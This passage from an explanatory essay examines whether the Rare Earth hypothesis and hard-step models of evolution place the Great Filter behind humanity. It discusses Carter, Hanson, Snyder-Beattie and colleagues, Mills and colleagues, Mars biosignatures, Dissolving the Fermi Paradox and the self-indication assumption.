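| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

All five locks open in time in only about one in 10,000 attempts. In those successful attempts, the last lock takes no longer on average than the fourth, although it is ten times as hard. A lock that usually takes 100 hours is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first, so if it opens within the hour, it could do so at almost any point in the time available. The same is true of the fourth lock, which usually takes ten hours.

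In symbols, let f₁ to fₙ be the chances per unit of time of completing n hard steps. The probability density for completing them after waits of t₁ to tₙ is

f₁e^(−f₁t₁) × … × fₙe^(−fₙtₙ) ≈ f₁ × … × fₙ

because each exponential is close to 1 when the expected wait is much longer than the time available. The waits have dropped out, so every way of dividing up the time is about equally likely. If the whole window has length W, each hard step takes W/(n + 1) on average, and the same amount is left at the end. Making a step harder makes success rarer, but has almost no effect on how long the step takes when everything succeeds.

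These are averages. Individual waits vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 76% of the mean, so the actual hard steps need not be evenly spaced.

### Carter's argument and the fossil dates

Hanson built on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Intelligent life appeared on Earth about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter asked how long evolution typically needs to produce it. If evolution needed far less than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. If it needed about the same time, the pace of evolution would match the lifetime of a star by coincidence, since the two are unrelated. Carter favored the possibility that evolution typically needs far longer. Intelligent life would then not appear in time on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would usually appear late.

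Carter expected Earth to stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. In later models, complex life has about one billion years left. If the whole habitable window is 5.2 billion years, four hard steps would leave an average of 1.04 billion years after the last one, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the number of steps could be as high as 12 in some analyses.

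In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues used fossil and genetic dates to estimate the rates of up to four evolutionary steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They began by treating every order of magnitude for each step's expected time as equally likely, from the doubling time of a fast bacterium to ten billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every step finished while Earth was habitable.

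With three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), the researchers started with a 27% probability that an Earth-like planet has at least a 1% chance of producing intelligent life. The dates cut this to about 0.2% by ruling out fast rates. As with the locks, the dates provided little evidence for distinguishing a slow step from an extremely slow one, so the estimated rarity of intelligence depends largely on how slow a step the researchers considered at the start. Still, reversing the result takes strong assumptions. Even a 10% probability that more than a tenth of such planets produce intelligence requires assuming that no step takes longer than 40 billion years on average.

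The Rare Earth hypothesis does not cover intelligence, so the most relevant version of the model is the one that stops at complex cells and allows for uncertainty in the dates. It gives a 16% probability to rates that would give a planet at least a 1% chance of completing both steps, so it supports the same conclusion much less strongly.

The calculation also assumes that our existence is not evidence of how common observers are. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. Under that rule, fast rates are more probable than slow ones, and intelligent life is probably common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set the rule aside because it would also make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence. Their objection is fair, but philosophers have not settled whether to accept the rule.

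### Windows that opened late

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues answer that there are several geological reasons, the best known being oxygen. The air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near today's only about 400 million years ago. They estimate that humans could have lived here reliably for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Humans may have appeared late because the conditions they needed appeared late. The same could be true of animals and complex cells, in which case no step would have to be hard.

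This account also has to explain why the important steps seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations other than improbability. The first group to make a step may have filled the available niche or changed the environment so that no other group could repeat it. Alternatively, other groups may have made the step and then died out without a trace.

An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily an evolutionary step could happen more than once without our knowing. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent structure for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* did it separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would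 almost certainly never have known about them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the oxygen explanation by adding two steps that could begin only when conditions allowed. This made faster rates more likely, but rates that give intelligent life less than a one-in-a-trillion chance still held over 60% of the probability. Late oxygen is therefore compatible with hard steps, although the very slow rates again come from the starting assumptions.

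The larger difficulty is that Carter's question also applies to oxygen, which took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to reach modern levels. Mills and colleagues think the rise was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had begun, and that it may have happened faster on other planets. They accept that if the rise was unlikely, hard steps in geology would replace the ones in biology. The coincidence in timing seems less strange for geology, since planetary interiors also cool over billions of years.

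In a 2026 study, Chris Doughty and his team propose that the pace of evolution depends on a planet's total plant growth as well as its age (*Is a nearby advanced alien civilization out there waiting to pounce*, The NAU Review, 2026). They estimate that TRAPPIST-1e, a planet orbiting a red dwarf 40 light-years away, would have captured only 21% as much carbon through photosynthesis as Earth has, despite being several billion years older, so any life there may still be microbial. This inference is based entirely on Earth's history, so it assumes that evolution elsewhere reaches the same stages at the same carbon totals.

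### The origin of complex cells

Complex cells, or eukaryotes, are the best test of these competing explanations. They have a nucleus and other internal parts, and every animal, plant and fungus is made of them. All living eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, which arose after a simple cell began living inside another around two billion years ago. The inner cell's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the larger cell with energy.

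The biochemist Nick Lane argues that complex life could not have evolved without the merger that produced mitochondria. Bacteria generate energy across their outer membrane, and as a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface. A bacterium the size of a eukaryote would have tens of thousands of times less energy to run on. Mitochondria solve this problem by providing many small energy-generating membranes inside the cell. If the merger worked only once in four billion years, among immense numbers of microbes, life on most planets probably never gets past microbes.

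Lane's energy argument provides the kind of mechanism that the second premise needs. It gives a good reason to think that large cells need something like mitochondria, but it doesn't show how often the mergers between cells that produce them occur, and Lane relies on the single origin for that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add two possible obstacles to such a merger. Cells normally swallow other cells with machinery that only eukaryotes have, so it isn't clear how the first host acquired its guest. Stray genetic material from the guest might also have ruined the host's proteins before the host evolved any defence.

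Mills and colleagues reply that there may have been several mergers, only one of which left living descendants. Some puzzling fossils more than half a billion years old look like early eukaryotes and could be the remains of lineages that died out. *Paulinella* makes it believable that such lineages disappeared, but it is weaker evidence of how easy the first merger was, because the amoeba was already a eukaryote and had equipment that the original host may have lacked.

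The timing doesn't settle how unlikely the merger that produced complex cells was either. Complex cells probably needed no more than 0.4% of today's oxygen, which the air may have held by 2.2 billion years ago. The earliest evidence of eukaryotes is 1.6 to 1.9 billion years old. A gap of 300 to 600 million years could mean that the merger was very unlikely, or that it was fairly easy but had to wait for something else. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that only a delay as short as some tens of millions of years would rule out an extremely improbable step. A second, independent origin would be far better evidence, because we could exist without it. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have arisen more than 40 times, so it cannot be extraordinarily difficult in general, although animals arose only once as far as anyone knows.

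### Biological bottlenecks and rare environments

If Lane is right, complex life could be rare even if planets like Earth are common. Suppose the galaxy has 250,000 planets with suitable conditions, which is Scherf, Lammer and Spross's best estimate of the maximum. If a rare environment were the only obstacle, all 250,000 would eventually have complex life. If complex life also required a biological step that takes one trillion years on average, and each planet had four billion years, only about 1,000 would develop it. Doubling the time available would roughly double that number, but it would not help a planet that needed a large moon and formed without one.

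Carter's argument gives Ward and Brownlee only limited support. Fossil dates are evidence about trial-and-error steps, but most of the conditions on Ward and Brownlee's list, including a large moon and a giant planet like Jupiter, are discrete steps that succeed or fail while the planets are forming. Evidence that complex cells were hard to evolve would support the conclusion that complex life is rare, but not the claim that it needs a large moon or a giant planet nearby.

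The Rare Earth hypothesis puts the main obstacle between microbes and animals, but the hardest steps could have come earlier or later. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two had to develop together. This is still a conjecture, but if it is correct, one of the main obstacles came before microbes as we know them and the other came after animals.

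Telescopes could help tell a rare environment from a bottleneck. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If it is rare, either photosynthesis is hard to evolve or few planets let oxygen build up. But bacteria can fill an atmosphere with oxygen by themselves, so complex cells could still be very rare in a galaxy full of oxygen-rich planets.

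## Whether a rare Earth would put the Great Filter behind us

A shortage of complex life would help explain why nobody has found another civilization. Hanson argued that an obstacle of this kind would also be good news for humanity. He described nine stages on the path from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through the universe:

1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that copy themselves, such as RNA
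3. Simple cells
4. Complex cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. Expansion through space

As far as we can see, nothing has ever reached stage nine. At least one of the transitions must therefore be very improbable, even though biologists and economists have plausible accounts of each. If the improbable transitions come before stage eight, the filter is early and humanity has already passed it. If they come after it, the filter is late and humanity will almost certainly fail to reach stage nine too.

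For a given rarity of expanding civilizations, the easier it was to reach our stage, the lower our chance of expanding. Suppose only one star in 10²² ever gives rise to an expanding civilization. If one star in 10²⁰ produces a civilization at our stage, such a civilization has a 1% chance of expanding. If one star in a million does, the chance is one in 10¹⁶.

### Whether anyone would expand

The argument depends on the premise that some civilizations would expand visibly. Without that premise, the Milky Way could hold thousands of civilizations that we haven't noticed. Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by their lack of success, because they have covered so little of the sky. An expanding civilization would be much harder to miss, since it would come to us.

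In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) imagined probes that land on a planet or asteroid, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onward. Hanson argued that a few willing colonists would be enough to start an expansion. Life on Earth has spread into nearly every place that can support it, and groups that expand soon outnumber those that stay. He expected the colonists to rebuild asteroids and even stars for their energy, in ways we would see.

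The main objection is that interstellar expansion may be impossible, or that no civilization bothers with it. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) lists possible barriers, including cost, politics, genetic decline and the limits of technology. Sagan and William Newman proposed that civilizations survive only if they first lose their territorial instincts. Bostrom and Hanson reply that such an explanation must hold for every civilization, because a single exception could fill the galaxy.

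This is a good reply to explanations based on preferences or politics, since a civilization has millions of years to change its mind. It fails if the barrier is physical. If no machine can survive the journey between stars, no civilization will be an exception. Hanson accepted that humanity would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the Solar System at any speed. A late filter could therefore be a limit on travel instead of a catastrophe.

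### A silent galaxy and a silent universe

To explain the silence, the filter has to be extremely strong. Hanson's illustration has eleven steps: finding the right planet around the right star, nine hard steps in evolution, and surviving long enough to expand. If each step has a one in 100 chance on average, the combined chance is

(10⁻²)¹¹ = 10⁻²²

The observable universe has roughly 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, or 10²² stars. If each star had about a 1 in 10²² chance of producing an expanding civilization, about one of them would do so. A hard step in evolution that reduces the odds by a factor of 100 has an expected wait of about 30 billion years.

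Only one of the eleven factors covers the star and planet, so Ward and Brownlee's conditions would have to account for far more of the filtering to put the Great Filter behind us. Suppose that, for whatever reasons, complex life arises on one planet per galaxy. We would find no other civilizations in the Milky Way because Earth is its one case. But complex life would also have arisen about 10¹¹ times in other galaxies, and something would still have to stop nearly all of those cases from leading to a visible expansion.

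Steps after the appearance of complex life could also form part of the filter. Hanson tentatively placed two hard steps after the spread of multicellular life: the type of egg that let animals breed on land, and language. If each step had a one in 100 chance of happening, and a civilization then had a one in 100 chance of surviving and expanding, one in a million planets with complex life would produce an expanding civilization. The table applies that figure to three levels of rarity.

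| Planets with complex life | Expected expansions in the Milky Way | Expected expansions in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250,000 per galaxy | 0.25 | 25 billion |
| One per galaxy | 0.000001 | 100,000 |
| One per 100,000 galaxies | 0.00000000001 | 1 |

With these later steps, even 250,000 planets with complex life could leave the Milky Way silent. One per galaxy is more than rare enough for that, but it leaves 100,000 expansions elsewhere. The last column overstates how many we could see, because we see distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, before many civilizations could have arisen in them, and nobody knows how obvious a rebuilt galaxy would be from so far away. Still, Rare Earth cannot account for a silent universe by itself unless complex life is much rarer than one planet per galaxy. The evidence for its planetary conditions does not come close to showing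 that. The conditions with defensible rates allowed up to 250,000 suitable planets in the Milky Way, and that number would have to fall by another factor of 250,000 to reach even one per galaxy.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars lifeless. If life had started twice in one planetary system, it would probably have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the Great Filter. Finding more complex organisms would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. He thought the fossil of a vertebrate-like animal would be the worst news ever printed in a newspaper.

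Suppose there is exactly one filter, and it is equally likely to be at the origin of life, at the origin of complex life, or in our future.

| Location of the filter | Before any discovery | After finding independent Martian microbes | After finding independent complex life on Mars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of life | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Origin of complex life | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Our future | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

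Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would fit the Rare Earth hypothesis. It would raise the probability of a late filter from one third to one half, and that of a filter at complex life by the same amount. Finding complex life that arose independently would count against the hypothesis and, in this example, make a late filter certain.

That certainty comes from leaving out other possible filters, such as one at the origin of intelligence. If intelligence is added as a fourth equally likely location, the probability of a late filter starts at one quarter, rises to one third if microbes are found on Mars, and reaches only one half if complex life is found.

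A lifeless Mars would be weaker evidence, because Mars might have stayed sterile even if life starts easily on more habitable planets. If Mars had a 50% chance of showing traces of life in cases where life starts easily, finding none would lower the probability of a late filter only from one third to one quarter.

All of this requires Martian life to have started independently. Impacts can throw rocks between planets, and microbes might survive the trip. If life began on Earth or Mars and spread to the other, Hanson noted, we would know little more than before about how easily life begins. Even if the two planets' microbes shared ancestors, complex life that evolved separately on Mars would still be informative, because the step to complexity would have happened twice.

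### The rock from Jezero Crater

The best candidate so far for a trace of Martian life comes from NASA's Perseverance rover, which has explored Jezero Crater since 2021. The rover drilled a sample called Sapphire Canyon from Cheyava Falls, a mudstone in an ancient river valley. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), published that September after a year of study, describes the sample as the mission's best candidate for signs of ancient microbial life. Stony Brook Medicine's *Martian Mudstone Evidence from the Perseverance Rover Is a Potential Biosignature* (2025) identifies the features of interest as small dark nodules and ring-shaped marks with dark rims and bleached centres.

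A further study in 2026 used the rover's laser instrument to identify large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and a second mudstone, as Eos reported in *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars*. The hundreds of detections were the most robust evidence of organic matter in the crater, according to a statement quoted by Gohd (2026) in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* But organic molecules can form without life. Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, reported that only samples returned to Earth could settle the matter, and the sample is still on Mars.

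For now, the rock should hardly change anyone's estimate of where the filter lies. Even if a laboratory showed that microbes made the marks, Bostrom's argument would also require evidence that those microbes were unrelated to life on Earth. Mudstone billions of years old may not preserve enough chemical detail to show that.

### Tests beyond the Solar System

Planets around other stars avoid most of the problem of shared ancestry, and there are far more of them. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how much a large space telescope could learn by looking for gases that suggest life. If a fraction η of planets shows signs of life, the number of planets that astronomers must observe to have a probability c of finding at least one such planet is

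N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η)

If astronomers studied about 60 rocky planets and found no detectable life on any of them, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such planets have detectable life. The largest version of LUVOIR, a proposed telescope, could study roughly that many.

A limit of 5% is far above the one in billions that a Great Filter at the origin of life might require. Finding life on several of the 60 planets would be much more informative, because it would quickly rule out such a filter. If most of the planets with life had only microbes that had barely changed the atmosphere, that would suggest an obstacle between the origin of life and a rich biosphere, much as Ward and Brownlee proposed.

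Astronomers could also search the same planets for industrial gases or waste heat. If all 60 had life and none showed technology, at most 5% of planets with life would have detectable technology, again with 95% confidence. If only three had life, the limit would be 64%, which is too weak to be useful.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that widespread technology would be good news because it would mean many civilizations had survived the stage we are in. Hanson thought that alien signals would be bad news. The two views concern different outcomes, survival and expansion. Many long-lived civilizations would show that technology isn't usually fatal, but would make it more puzzling that none had spread through the galaxy.

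### What an early filter leaves open

An early filter removes one reason for pessimism. If hardly any planets produce a civilization, we can explain the silence without a later disaster, and our estimate of humanity's chances depends on other evidence about each danger. An early filter does not show that those chances are good. In Hanson's illustration, ten of the eleven steps are behind us, yet humanity has only a 1% chance of completing the last one. If the earlier steps had been 100 times harder still, the sky would look about equally empty whether that chance was 1% or 99%. Bostrom also accepts that there could be one severe filter behind us and another ahead.

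Bostrom argues that a late filter would have to stop virtually every advanced civilization. If 10,000 civilizations in the Milky Way had reached our stage and 99% of them had then destroyed themselves, 100 would have been left to expand. A collapse like that of the Roman Empire would not be enough, because a delay of a thousand years is trivial on a cosmic timescale.

The existential risks he lists are nuclear war, an engineered germ, environmental disaster, an asteroid impact, war or terrorism with advanced new weapons, superintelligent AI with destructive goals, physics experiments that go wrong, and a permanent global dictatorship. He thinks asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for a late filter because some civilizations would escape them by luck. A more likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that destroys nearly all of them. Nobody has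 identified a danger known to do this. Nuclear war could be a serious threat to humanity and still destroy far too few civilizations to explain why we have detected no others.

### Whether the silence needs explaining

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the apparent paradox comes from putting single guesses into the Drake equation when the true values are extremely uncertain. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the galaxy has a million other civilizations or none. The expected number is 500,000, but an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise them, because they gave it a 50% chance.

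"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" replaces the single guesses for each term in the Drake equation with ranges meant to reflect current scientific uncertainty. For the rate at which life begins, it estimates that the uncertainty covers more than 100 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account that we have found no sign of other civilizations, the paper gives a 52% probability that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

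Taking the silence into account raised the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. The 53% assumes only that searches of about 1,000 stars have found nothing. The 99.6% relies on the argument that a civilization elsewhere in the galaxy would probably have settled the galaxy by now. The larger increases therefore depend on Hanson's premise about expansion.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also found that the silence is mainly evidence for an early filter. Their range for how long civilizations last runs from 100 years to ten billion, so a short lifetime can reduce the number of civilizations by a factor of at most 100 million. A low chance of life arising could reduce it by vastly more. So when they ruled out crowded galaxies, their estimates of the early factors changed much more than their estimate of how long civilizations last.

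The conclusion of "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" doesn't depend on the Rare Earth hypothesis. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord assumed that each planetary system has between 0.1 and one Earth-like planet on average, although they noted that Rare Earth arguments could put the figure below 10⁻¹².

The ranges are guesses that reflect how little we know, and a biologist who was confident that life starts easily would get a different answer. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of the uncertainty about life's origin. The silence would then become stronger evidence of a late filter, unless the later evolutionary steps remained just as uncertain. The calculation is still a good answer to anyone who treats the silence as a sign of doom without first showing that the early steps were easy.

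### Whether our existence points to a late filter

The answer changes again under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to universes with more observers. Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that this favours a late filter.

Two hypothetical galaxies each have a million suitable planets and produce one expanding civilization. In the galaxy with an early filter, only one planet reaches our stage, and its civilization expands. In the galaxy with a late filter, all million planets reach our stage, and all but one then fail. If the two galaxies start out equally probable, the self-indication assumption makes the late filter a million times more probable. The same reasoning counts against the Rare Earth hypothesis, because a galaxy with little complex life has few observers.

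One reply is to reject the assumption, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did. But *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who adopts an alternative must accept a different doomsday argument, which predicts from the number of people born so far that humanity will probably not last much longer. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compared three rival principles, of which at most one can be correct. All three could raise the estimated probability of extinction, although the results of one varied with the details of the model.

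Another reply accepts the self-indication assumption and applies it to simulated people too. A civilization that spread through space might run computer simulations containing huge numbers of people who believe they live at our stage. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that the assumption would then favour our being in such a simulation over our facing a late filter. This avoids the prediction of doom, but it requires believing that we are probably simulated.

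Grace's argument is also less specific about extinction than the word "doomsday" suggests. The self-indication assumption favours galaxies in which many civilizations reach our stage and few expand. A galaxy would fit that description equally well if most of its civilizations lasted for millions of years but never found a way to travel between the stars.
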